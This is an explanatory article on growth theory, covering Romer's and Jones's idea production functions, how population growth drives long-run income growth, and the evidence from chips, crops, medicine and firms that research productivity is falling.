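# Population growth, rising research difficulty and automation in models of technological progress

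## How growth models explain technological progress

Growth theory, a branch of economics, studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. In the United States, output per person has risen by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Extra machines cannot sustain such a rise on their own, since each one adds less than the one before. Growth theorists therefore look to technology, which many of them treat as the product of research. People do the research, and in many models each innovation requires more of it than the last. In those models, progress continues only while the number of researchers keeps growing. A population that grows by 0.7 percent a year takes about a century to double, so it adds new researchers slowly. Machines that do research might multiply much faster. Can automated research make technological progress accelerate, even though each innovation takes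 more research than the last?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude that growth becomes explosive if the feedback from better technology and higher output into further research is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Any such condition depends on how research turns into technology and on a property that distinguishes ideas from other things an economy produces.

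### Ideas and ordinary goods

Ideas are nonrival, meaning that, unlike with most goods, one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. Giving a million workers computers requires building a million computers, but once somebody has written the spreadsheet's code, a million workers can use it at the same time.

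A skill, like a computer, can be used in only one place at a time. Paul Romer gives the example of the ability to add in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the paper at the centre of his 2018 Nobel prize. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. A design outlives its inventor, and copying it costs next to nothing compared with creating it.

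This property creates increasing returns to scale, meaning that if an economy doubles all its inputs, including ideas, output more than doubles. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles production without any more design work. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design and obtained a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, doubling all its inputs would have tripled the total storage it produced.

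In the simplest version of the model, output equals the technology level times the number of workers. Doubling the technology level therefore doubles output per worker, while doubling the number of workers leaves it unchanged. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas with machines it depends on the number per person. Adding car workers, for example, produces more cars but no more cars per worker. Adding researchers can raise everybody's income because everyone can use all the ideas they produce.

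Developing a nonrival design still costs money. If the firm in Romer's example sold its drives at the cost of making one more, the revenue would cover the factory and its workers' wages but leave nothing for the engineers' 10,000 hours. Firms pay for research because patents or secrecy let them charge more than the cost of making one more unit for a while. The number of researchers therefore depends on economic incentives, although the simplest models assume that a fixed fraction of the population does research.

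### The idea production function

Jones relates research to technology through what economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the technology level, the stock of usable ideas. Nobody can count ideas in comparable units, so economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, which is how much output a given set of inputs yields. R is research effort, the quality-adjusted amount of research work done in a year by people or machines.

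The duplication parameter λ (lambda) determines how much additional research adds when done at the same time as other research. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles growth. Below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly repeat each other's work. The difficulty parameter β (beta) determines how quickly proportional improvements get harder as technology advances. At β = 0, they do not get harder. Above 0, the same research effort brings a smaller percentage gain when technology is more advanced.

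Suppose that technology currently grows by 1 percent a year. (Many authors put a constant in front of the formula to match such a figure; choosing the unit of research effort does the same job.) The effect of each parameter is then a matter of arithmetic:

| λ | β | Growth if research effort doubles | Growth if technology has doubled and effort has not changed | Effort needed to restore 1 percent growth after technology has doubled |
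|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 1% | the same |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 4 times |
| 1 | 3 | 2% | 0.125% | 8 times |

The last column shows how much the research effort needed for steady growth rises each time technology doubles, a factor of 2^(β/λ). For a given β, more duplication of research (a lower λ) makes this factor larger. The last row is close to the aggregate US figure that Jones reports, a β of about 3 if λ is 1, though estimates for single technologies vary widely.

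Some sources use another letter. Multiplying both sides of the formula by A turns the growth rate into the absolute yearly increase in technology, which calculus writes as dA/dt:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Authors who start from this version usually write the exponent on A as φ (phi), where φ = 1 − β, so β values of 0, 1 and 3 correspond to φ values of 1, 0 and −2. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers find new ones, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady. When φ is negative, even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder.

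### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

Romer's 1990 paper uses the special case λ = 1 and β = 0, in which the yearly increase in technology is proportional to the research workforce multiplied by the technology level. Romer reasoned that an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because today's engineer can use everything people have learned since then. Patents do not prevent this, because rival inventors can still study them. Under this equation, a constant research workforce sustains a constant growth rate forever, and a larger workforce sustains a higher rate.

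This result depends entirely on strict proportionality to A, because any weaker dependence would make growth slow down. Romer acknowledged this, calling unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model." He chose the proportional form partly because it was convenient and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

Five years later, Jones (1995) tested this assumption against historical data in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. In Japan it had grown from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If growth were proportional to research effort, a US growth rate of 2 percent in 1950 would have risen to 10 percent by the late 1980s. Instead,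 productivity growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and it drifted down in France and Japan. US growth had not risen over a longer period either. Jones fitted a trend line to US output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987, where it overshot the actual figure by only about 5 percent.

Noise in the growth rates could hide only a small rise. Jones's confidence interval leaves room for an increase of almost 1.9 percentage points between the decades before 1929 and those after 1950, much less than the eight points in the example above. Research effort rose strongly in all four countries and in their combined total, so the trend remains even if ideas cross borders and a single country is the wrong unit. The remaining possibility is that some other force happened to reduce productivity growth by just enough to offset the increase in research, but Jones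 found this explanation too contrived to accept.

A companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), kept most of Romer's model but changed the research equation so that β, in the notation above, is greater than zero. Flat growth is then expected even as research effort rises, because the extra researchers only offset the extra difficulty. The change also ties the long-run growth rate to population growth. Jones (2019) notes in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's contributions, that William Nordhaus had already derived steady growth proportional to population growth in 1969, a result that looked like a limitation of the model from Romer's standpoint.

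The same review contains an observation that I think deserves more attention than it gets.

If β is exactly zero, growth does not require ideas to be nonrival. Even if knowledge were as rival as a machine, a constant number of researchers would still make knowledge and income per person grow at a constant rate, because exponential growth is built into the equation. If β is above zero, growth in income instead comes from growth in the number of people looking for ideas, and it reaches everyone only because everyone can use the same ideas.

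### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

The value of β also decides what happens over time when research effort stays fixed. With the constant set to one, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β)

and its solutions fall into three groups.

When β = 0, the yearly increase is proportional to the level already reached. Growth is then exponential, with a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

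When β is above 0 and research effort is constant, technology keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero. With β = 1, the level rises by the same absolute amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A permanent 1 percent increase in effort eventually makes technology λ/β percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r. The growth rate still falls back towards zero after such an increase unless effort keeps growing.

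When β is below 0, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier. Growth is then hyperbolic, or explosive, meaning that its rate rises so fast that the modeled level of technology becomes infinite at a finite date. With β = −1 and a starting growth rate of 1 percent a year, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 100 years, so the equation has no finite solution at year 100.

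Growth can also be faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic, though no value of β produces this while effort is fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a study of AI systems that improve their successors, gives dA/dt = A log(A) as its main example. Here the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of technology and rises exponentially. Technology therefore grows double-exponentially, meaning that its exponent itself grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. As a result, technology eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

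| Equation, up to a constant | Kind of growth | First three doublings, starting from 1 percent growth | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = 1 (β = 1) | slowing | 100, 200 and 400 years | no |
| dA/dt = A (β = 0) | exponential | 69, 69 and 69 years | no |
| dA/dt = A log(A), from A = 2 | double-exponential | 48, 28 and 20 years | no |
| dA/dt = A² (β = −1) | hyperbolic | 50, 25 and 12.5 years | yes, after 100 years |

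Ord's general test is to add up the time that each small gain in A takes, all the way to infinity. If the sum is finite, there is a date at which the equation blows up. (Ord writes r for the exponent on A, so the r in that paper is not the returns to research λ/β.)

In older work, "explosive" can cover both cases. Jones used the word in 1995 for growth when β is zero and the population is growing. If λ = 1 and the research force grows by 0.7 percent a year, the growth rate of technology also rises by 0.7 percent a year. A growth rate of 1 percent then reaches 2 percent in about a century and 4 percent in the century after that. This double-exponential growth accelerates without limit but does not become infinite at any date.

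A hyperbolic equation can be useful even if technology never becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The paper notes that the population was still finite a month before that date. Ord interprets such dates to mean that some force missing from the equation must take over before them. Until it does, the equation may still describe growth better than an exponential does, and A can rise very far in that time.

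One possible missing force is the time that each round of improvement takes. In the equations above, every gain in technology speeds up research at once, but in reality a person or machine first has to design the better tool, build it and put it to work. Ord shows that if each round takes at least some minimum time, technology cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date. An increase proportional to A², which gives a hyperbola in continuous time, gives only double-exponential growth in rounds of equal length. Technology could still reach infinity at a finite date if rounds took 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter and so on, but Ord considers it highly unlikely that their length can shrink all the way to zero. Growth rates that climb from 10 to 20 to 30 percent would therefore be dramatic, but they would not prove that growth is hyperbolic.

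## Population growth as the source of long-run growth

When β is above zero, steady growth needs ever more research effort. As long as people do all the research, that effort cannot grow faster than the population forever. The idea production function gives the exact growth rate that a growing population can support.

### From population growth to income growth

Jones derives the rate in the simple model without capital, where a fixed share of the population does research and everybody else makes goods. Output per person is then A times the share of people who make goods, so it grows at the same rate as A.

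Research effort is a fixed share of the population too, so it grows at the population growth rate n. What remains is to find how fast A grows on a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at its own constant rate. The growth rate of A equals R^λ × A^(−β), which stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. R^λ grows at λ × n and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

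growth of income per person = growth of A = (λ/β) × n = r × n

Economists call growth of this kind semi-endogenous, because it comes from research inside the model but continues only while research effort grows.

Aggregate US data suggest an r of about 0.32, so population growth of 1 percent a year supports growth in income per person of 0.32 percent a year. If the population grows 0.7 percent a year, income per person grows about 0.22 percent a year and takes about 300 years to double. At the familiar income growth rate of 2 percent, doubling takes 35 years.

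If technology starts out growing at a different rate, its growth rate moves towards r × n. When technology grows faster than that, research difficulty rises faster than research effort can offset, and growth slows. The speed of this adjustment varies widely. In Jones's calculations for an economy slowing from 2 percent to a long-run 1 percent, half of the slowdown takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. By the same formula, with λ = 1 and a population growing by 0.7 percent, technology growth would take 29 years to fall halfway from 1 percent to 0.22 percent.

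The long-run growth rate depends only on n and r. If a country permanently doubles the share of its people who do research, technology eventually ends up about 25 percent higher than it otherwise would have been (2^0.32 = 1.25), but its growth rate returns to r × n. Economists call this kind of gain a level effect.

This model arguably just replaces one special assumption with another. Romer needed the increase in technology to be exactly proportional to technology, and Jones needs the increase in population to be exactly proportional to population. Jones replies that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, whereas there is no similar reason for ideas to do so. That is a good defence of assuming exponential population growth, but it gives no reason to expect the growth rate to stay positive.

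### Why growth has been faster than the formula

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, several times what population growth can explain. Jones splits the 2 percent into its sources with a rough growth accounting:

| Source of US growth since 1950 | Percentage points a year | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| More years of education | 0.5 | School cannot take up more than a whole life |
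| More people in work | 0.2 | Employment cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | At best, no talent is misallocated |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Nothing, while the population grows |

Population growth supplied 0.3 of the 2 percentage points. Jones puts this share at around 20 percent in the 2022 paper and, more exactly, at about 15 percent in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023). The table leaves out machines and buildings because they grew at the same rate as output and so made no separate contribution.

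Some of these figures are more certain than others. Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade, and a year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by 5 to 7 percent, so schooling added about half a percentage point a year. The share of Americans in work rose from around 55 to 62 percent, largely because more women took jobs. The figure for talent comes from research by Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues on the decline of discrimination. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Jones describes the talent figure as pencilled in because other work found that the allocation of resources within US manufacturing had worsened.

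The last two rows are the least certain. Subtracting the other sources leaves 1 point of growth for new ideas, and the data do not show how much of that came from a larger population rather than a larger share of people in research. Jones assumes an r of one third and a labour force growing by 1 percent a year, which assigns a third of a point to population and the rest to research intensity. With an r of one half, population would have supplied half a point, or a quarter of all growth. Even then, most growth since 1950 would have come from sources with an upper limit.

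Education seems to be near its limit. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s got almost 14, but later cohorts have got no more. Research is much further from any limit. Jones reports that the United States spent around 1 percent of its output on research, software and entertainment in the 1930s and more than 6 percent in recent years. This share could still rise. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people.

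Jones therefore also calculates how much "finding new Einsteins" might raise incomes. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers in the world could rise by a factor of 3 or even 7. With an r of one third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44 or 91 percent. If half of the effect came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth. Jones cites an estimate by Brouillette that removing the barriers that keep women from becoming inventors could add up to 0.3 points more in the United States, where women were less than 12 percent of inventors in 2016. These additions are large compared with a base of 0.2 or 0.3 percent and could postpone the slowdown for generations, but they would not bring back 2 percent growth by themselves.

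### People, researchers and research effort

The formula uses n for the growth of research effort, but the two are equal only in the long run. The research workforce is the population times the share of people who do research. Research effort is that workforce adjusted for quality. In any period, then,

growth of research effort = population growth + growth of the research share + growth of researcher quality

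The research workforce has grown much faster than the population. Jones reports that US research employment rose by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If these slower rates were permanent, long-run growth would fall by the same proportion, about a third. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, because the combined rate was 3.2 percent before 2003 and 3.0 percent after. However, it is hard to know how much Chinese research in those years produced new technology and how much caught up with existing technology.

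US productivity growth has slowed over the same period. In private business it averaged 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022, according to Jones. The slowdown was worse in manufacturing, the sector that statisticians measure best, which counts against the common explanation that statistics miss the value of free online services. Slower growth in the number of researchers is a possible cause, but the fact that the two trends coincide is weak evidence for it.

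Better researchers could permanently make up for a lack of additional ones only if their quality grew exponentially. Twenty years of education may double what a researcher gets done, but if the next generation also gets twenty years, it is no better than the last. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, human capital does grow without limit. As Jones points out, the model requires a child whose parents have twice as much human capital to learn twice as much in every hour of school. There is essentially no evidence for this, and if it were true, rising education in the twentieth century should have made growth accelerate.

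### Whose population counts

Luxembourg, like nearly every country, uses technology that people elsewhere invented. A country's own population growth is therefore a poor predictor of its long-run income growth. Jones (2022) argues in *The End of Economic Growth* that the relevant population is that of all the countries that create ideas, which may eventually mean the whole world.

The group of countries doing frontier research has expanded. In 1970 China and India were too poor to contribute much. Jones notes that by 2013–2016, Tsinghua University in Beijing was producing more of the most highly cited papers in science and engineering than any other university. When a country joins the frontier, research effort rises faster than population for a while, as it does when the share of people doing research rises. After the last large country has joined, only population growth can keep raising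 research effort.

A growth rate of 0.7 percent is a little below the current rate for the world population and above that for the United States. *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024), the newest full set of UN projections, projects that the world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline. The UN puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from its estimate of about 30 percent a decade earlier. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) lists yearly growth rates from the same projections of 0.83 percent in 2026 and 0.5 percent by 2046, so world population growth should pass through 0.7 percent some time in the 2030s.

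US population growth has already slowed, from 1.0 percent in the year to July 2024 to 0.5 percent in the year to July 2025, mostly because net immigration fell from 2.7 to 1.3 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects average growth of 0.3 percent a year over the next decade in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026). It expects deaths to outnumber births from 2030, and the population to stop growing in 2056 and then shrink.

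Here is what each rate would support if it lasted forever, with r = 0.32:

| Population growth | Percent a year | Long-run income growth, percent a year | Years for income to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2026 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 260 |
| Running example | 0.7 | 0.22 | 310 |
| World, 2046 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 430 |
| United States, next decade | 0.3 | 0.10 | 720 |
| United States, 2037–2056 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 2,200 |

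The world total may be too optimistic, because much of the coming growth will be in countries that so far do little frontier research. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) lists UN projections for several regions that do a lot of it. Between 2024 and 2100, the population rises by 22 percent in the United States but falls by 7 percent in Western Europe, 55 percent in China and 57 percent in South Korea. Their combined population falls by 37 percent, or about 0.6 percent a year. Even the American increase is doubtful, because it depends on high immigration that the UN may well revise downward and conflicts with CBO's expectation of decline after 2056. An assumption of 0.7 percent is therefore generous for the second half of the century unless India and other growing countries join frontier research on a large scale.

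### When technology produced people

For most of history, population growth depended on technology. Better technology fed more people, and more people found more ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this feedback loop and compared the model with population estimates going back a million years.

Land is fixed in the model, so adding people lowers output per person. The population grows when income per person is above the level at which births balance deaths, and shrinks when it is below. An invention such as farming therefore eventually increases the population but not income per person. If land earns a third of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people. In the simplest version, with λ = 1 and β = 0, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. The population's growth rate is then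 also proportional to its size, which makes growth hyperbolic.

Rising difficulty does not necessarily stop the acceleration. To keep technology growing at a steady rate, research effort has to rise by 1/r percent for each 1 percent gain in technology, or by about 3.1 percent if r is 0.32. If each 1 percent gain brings 3 percent more people, growth stays roughly steady. In a version of Kremer's model that includes capital and gives land a share of only a tenth, a 1 percent gain supports 10 percent more people, far more than the 3.1 percent needed, so growth accelerates.

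The historical record fits the loop quite well. By Kremer's figures, the world population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Across the whole record, population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. The early numbers are guesses from archaeology, but no plausible error in them would mean that the growth rate was actually constant.

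A trend over time could still have some other cause, so Kremer also compared separate populations. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another for more than ten thousand years. If larger populations find more ideas, the most populous regions should have been the most advanced by 1500, when European voyages restored contact. The regions ranked as predicted. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmania was fourth. Its people lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Tiny Flinders Island came last, as its inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. Five regions make a small sample, though, and they also differed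 in other ways, such as the quality of their land.

Rising income broke the loop. Once technology advanced faster than the population could grow, output per person began to rise. At low incomes, extra output had meant more surviving children, but as incomes rose, parents' time became more valuable, education became more important, and people chose smaller families. This change is called the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at over 2 percent a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). People still produce ideas, but those ideas no longer increase the population, so growth tends towards r × n.

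Kremer's own estimates imply an r of 2, about six times the figure used here. This assumes that 1 percent population growth permanently produces 2 percent technology growth. If Jones's accounting is roughly right, most of that technology growth came from temporary sources and the true r is much lower.

### A shrinking population

The formula does not apply when n is negative, because it would imply that technology declines, whereas people in this model do not forget ideas. Jones solves the idea production function for a population that falls at a constant rate and finds that knowledge rises towards a ceiling. Income per person levels off while the population dwindles. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson about falling fertility.

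This is because a shrinking workforce can do only a finite amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. With λ = 1, technology therefore ends up at the level a constant workforce would reach after a century. Starting from technology growth of 1 percent a year, Jones finds that income levels off 60 to 90 percent above today's, depending on the values of λ and β. If the four regions above did all the world's research and kept shrinking by 0.6 percent a year, income would level off about 80 percent above today's.

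Income also reaches a ceiling in Romer's model, where β = 0, but the ceiling is higher. The same 1 percent decline in population leaves income 170 percent above today's level. If the population is constant instead of falling, there is no ceiling, because a constant number of researchers keeps raising technology without limit. A small difference in family size therefore has a very large effect in the long run. Without migration, a population holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman. The world average is 2.3, and more than half of all countries are already below 2.1, according to the UN Population Division.

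Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida found a case in which incomes grow forever while the population falls. Fewer people share the same machines, so each has more to work with. This case assumes that machines never wear out. Jones shows that if they do, capital per person keeps rising only if the population falls faster than the machines decay. Populations decline by perhaps 1 percent a year or less, while capital loses 3 to 5 percent of its value a year or more, so growth of this kind looks implausible.

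A better reason for doubt is that nobody knows whether fertility will stay low for centuries. As Jones acknowledges, groups with large families could become a larger share of the population. Governments could also make it easier to raise children. But when Jones lets people choose how many children to have, a society that delays the best policy for too long can remain stuck with a falling population even after adopting it.

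## Rising difficulty of innovation and how it is measured

The growth rates above use an r of about 0.32, which comes from setting β to 3.1 and λ to 1. This β is based on data showing that research effort has risen enormously while growth has not. Economists largely agree on the data but disagree about the explanation.

Rising difficulty means a β above zero. With λ = 1, keeping growth steady after technology doubles takes 2^β times as much effort. That is 8.6 times as much if β is 3.1, the estimate for the US economy, and 1.15 times if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips.

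### Difficulty, duplication and limits

Duplicated effort can look like rising difficulty. If a country doubles its research staff and many of the newcomers repeat what others are already doing, output per researcher falls even though no problem has become harder. It recovers as soon as the extra staff leave. A fall caused by rising difficulty would remain after they left, because difficulty depends on how far technology has advanced.

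Research effort and technology have nearly always risen together, so the history of one economy gives a much better estimate of the ratio β/λ than of β alone. With steady growth, the same data give a β of 3.1 if λ is 1 and 1.55 if λ is 0.5. The long-run growth rate is the same in both cases because r, which equals λ/β, is still 0.32.

Growth does not have to slow when innovation gets harder. Chip makers kept up the same pace for four decades by hiring more researchers.

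A constant β above zero does not imply a final limit to technology. At a β of 3.1, each doubling of technology takes 8.6 times as many years of research work as the previous one, but every doubling remains possible. An engine that turns 60 percent of its fuel's energy into motion, by contrast, can never double its efficiency, however many engineers work on it. Close to a ceiling like this, the measured β would rise without bound.

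### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate of A = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the percentage growth that one unit of research effort brings. It is constant in Romer's equation. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures it for the whole economy and also for single products and firms. A growing variety of products could lower the economy-wide figure by spreading researchers more thinly, even if research on each product stayed equally productive.

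The article summarised in Bui's (2025) slides, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, usually measures research effort by dividing research budgets by the wages of highly educated workers, since spending is easier to observe than the number of researchers. Bui describes the result as the number of researchers that a budget could hire. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, its research effort has not changed. Adjusting only for consumer prices would count part of the pay rise as additional research.

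For the US economy, the output is growth in total factor productivity, averaged by decade since the 1930s. The input is investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category made up mainly of research, software and entertainment. Official statistics subtract the contribution of these products from productivity growth, so this output measure adds it back.

Research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year, halving about every 13 years. β is this rate of decline divided by the growth rate of technology, so a β of 3.1 corresponds to technology growth of about 1.65 percent a year, or a doubling every 42 years. In those 42 years, research productivity halves a little over three times, which gives the same 8.6-fold increase in effort.

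### Computer chips

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured the research behind this growth by adding up the R&D budgets of more than 35 companies, including early ones such as Fairchild. They weighted the budgets of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba by the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors.

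By 2014, keeping chip density growing at the same pace took 18 times the research effort it had in 1971. Jones points out that if β had been zero, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold. Density would then have been doubling about every six weeks.

Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than for the economy as a whole, yet β is only 0.2 because chips improved so quickly. Their density doubled more than 21 times in the period, and each doubling raised the effort needed by only about 15 percent. Bui suggests that the low β is also why research on chips grew so fast, since additional effort brought large gains.

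The size of the fall depends on which budgets are included. Bui lists falls ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold, and one of 347-fold for Intel alone. But dividing the yearly decline in each version by 35 percent gives a β between 0.14 and 0.39, so β for chips is low in every version.

### Crops, medicine and firms

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the output is growth in the average US yield per acre. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. One measure of research covers only spending on better seeds, while a broader one also includes crop protection such as pesticides.

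Research effort on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because yield growth slowed by more than half. On a broader measure of research effort, effort rose 5-fold and productivity fell 12-fold. The productivity of cotton research rose by 1.3 percent a year on that measure, which is an exception to the claim in the article's abstract that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

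Yields also depend on weather and land. If farmers had been farming worse and worse land, average yields would understate what the research achieved. The paper argues that the acreage of some crops has shrunk, and that land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast to explain the result.

The drug figures come from *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), in which Bloom and colleagues count the new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while approvals showed little trend. Approvals per unit of research fell 11-fold by 2007 and then recovered somewhat, leaving a 5-fold decline by 2014. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a simple count treats a minor drug and a major one alike.

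They therefore also estimated how many years of life people gained from lower death rates for particular diseases. Here they measured research effort by the number of scientific publications or, more narrowly, of publications on clinical trials:

| Disease | Fall in research productivity, all publications | Fall in research productivity, clinical trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, all types | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
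| Breast cancer | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

I trust these numbers less than those for chips or crops. Researchers can publish more papers without doing more research, and the measured decline in the productivity of cancer research ranges from almost none to large depending on which papers are counted. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterward, so research may not get steadily harder from the start of a field.

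The evidence on firms covers more of the economy, but sales growth is a poor measure of technology because a company's sales can stagnate when a competitor does better research. Among 469 listed US companies followed over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold, and sales growth per unit of research effort fell 9.2-fold. US census data on manufacturing firms include the number of scientists, so research effort can be measured without adjusting for wages. Research productivity measured this way still declines by 6 percent a year.

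Research productivity has also fallen in other countries. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that it fell by 5.2 percent a year in German firms, which again means halving about every 13 years. In China, the research effort of listed firms grew by 21.9 percent a year from 2001 to 2019, and their research productivity fell even faster than in Germany. Part of the Chinese decline probably occurred because it became harder to gain from catching up with foreign technology, and that part is weak evidence about the difficulty of research at the frontier.

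### How wages affect the estimates

Dividing by the average graduate's wage may overstate the growth in research effort and make research look less productive than it was. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. The average graduate's wage would then have risen more slowly than the wage of a graduate of constant ability.

Bloom and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they let wages grow one percentage point a year faster than the data show, β for the US economy fell from 3.1 to 2.5. When they used GDP per person in place of wages, it fell to 2.6. The table gives their results with GDP per person:

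| Technology | Period | Research productivity, percent a year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Productivity in chip making | 1975–2011 | −4.4 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | −2.4 | 28 | 1.5 |
| Agriculture, world research | 1980–2010 | −4.7 | 15 | 2.8 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | −8.7 | 8 | 6.3 |
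| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.0 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.2 | 11 | 5.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.2 | 21 | 2.8 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | −5.0 | 14 | 5.6 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −2.1 | 32 | 2.4 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | −2.2 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.4 | rising | −1.8 |
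| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −10.3 | 7 | 1.0 |

A β of 2.6 would raise r from 0.32 to 0.38. A population growing by 0.7 percent a year would then support income growth of 0.27 percent instead of 0.22 percent, which is still far below 2 percent.

β depends on the unit of progress, so chips can have a β of 0.2 even though the economy that uses them has one of around 3. Suppose that each doubling of chip density raised the technology level of the whole economy by 5 percent. Chip makers would have to double density about 14 times to double the economy's technology level, and the effort needed would rise by 15 percent with each doubling. Measured in units of economy-wide technology, the β of chip research would be about 2.8. The low β for chip density therefore doesn't mean that chip research is free of the rising difficulty found elsewhere.

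### What counts as research and as progress

The US figure could be wrong because it measures research by investment in intellectual property products, which includes films and music. Bloom and colleagues compared this investment with the number of full-time researchers in the United States and found that the two had grown by very similar amounts. The number of researchers in all OECD countries rose 3.4-fold after 1981, and using that measure instead would make the decline in research productivity about as large or larger.

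Some inputs are not measured, such as useful knowledge that spills over from other fields. Leaving them out would exaggerate the fall in research productivity only if they had grown more slowly than the measured inputs. In that case, the authors argue, the decline in spillovers is part of the decline in research productivity. That is reasonable as accounting, but it makes β a less reliable guide to why research productivity fell, because spillovers might shrink for reasons unrelated to how advanced technology is.

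Mismeasured output is a less promising objection. Research effort in these cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to double just as often, rising from 2 percent to between 13 and 32 percent over 40 years. A measurement error of one percentage point of growth every year is too small to account for such a rise going unrecorded.

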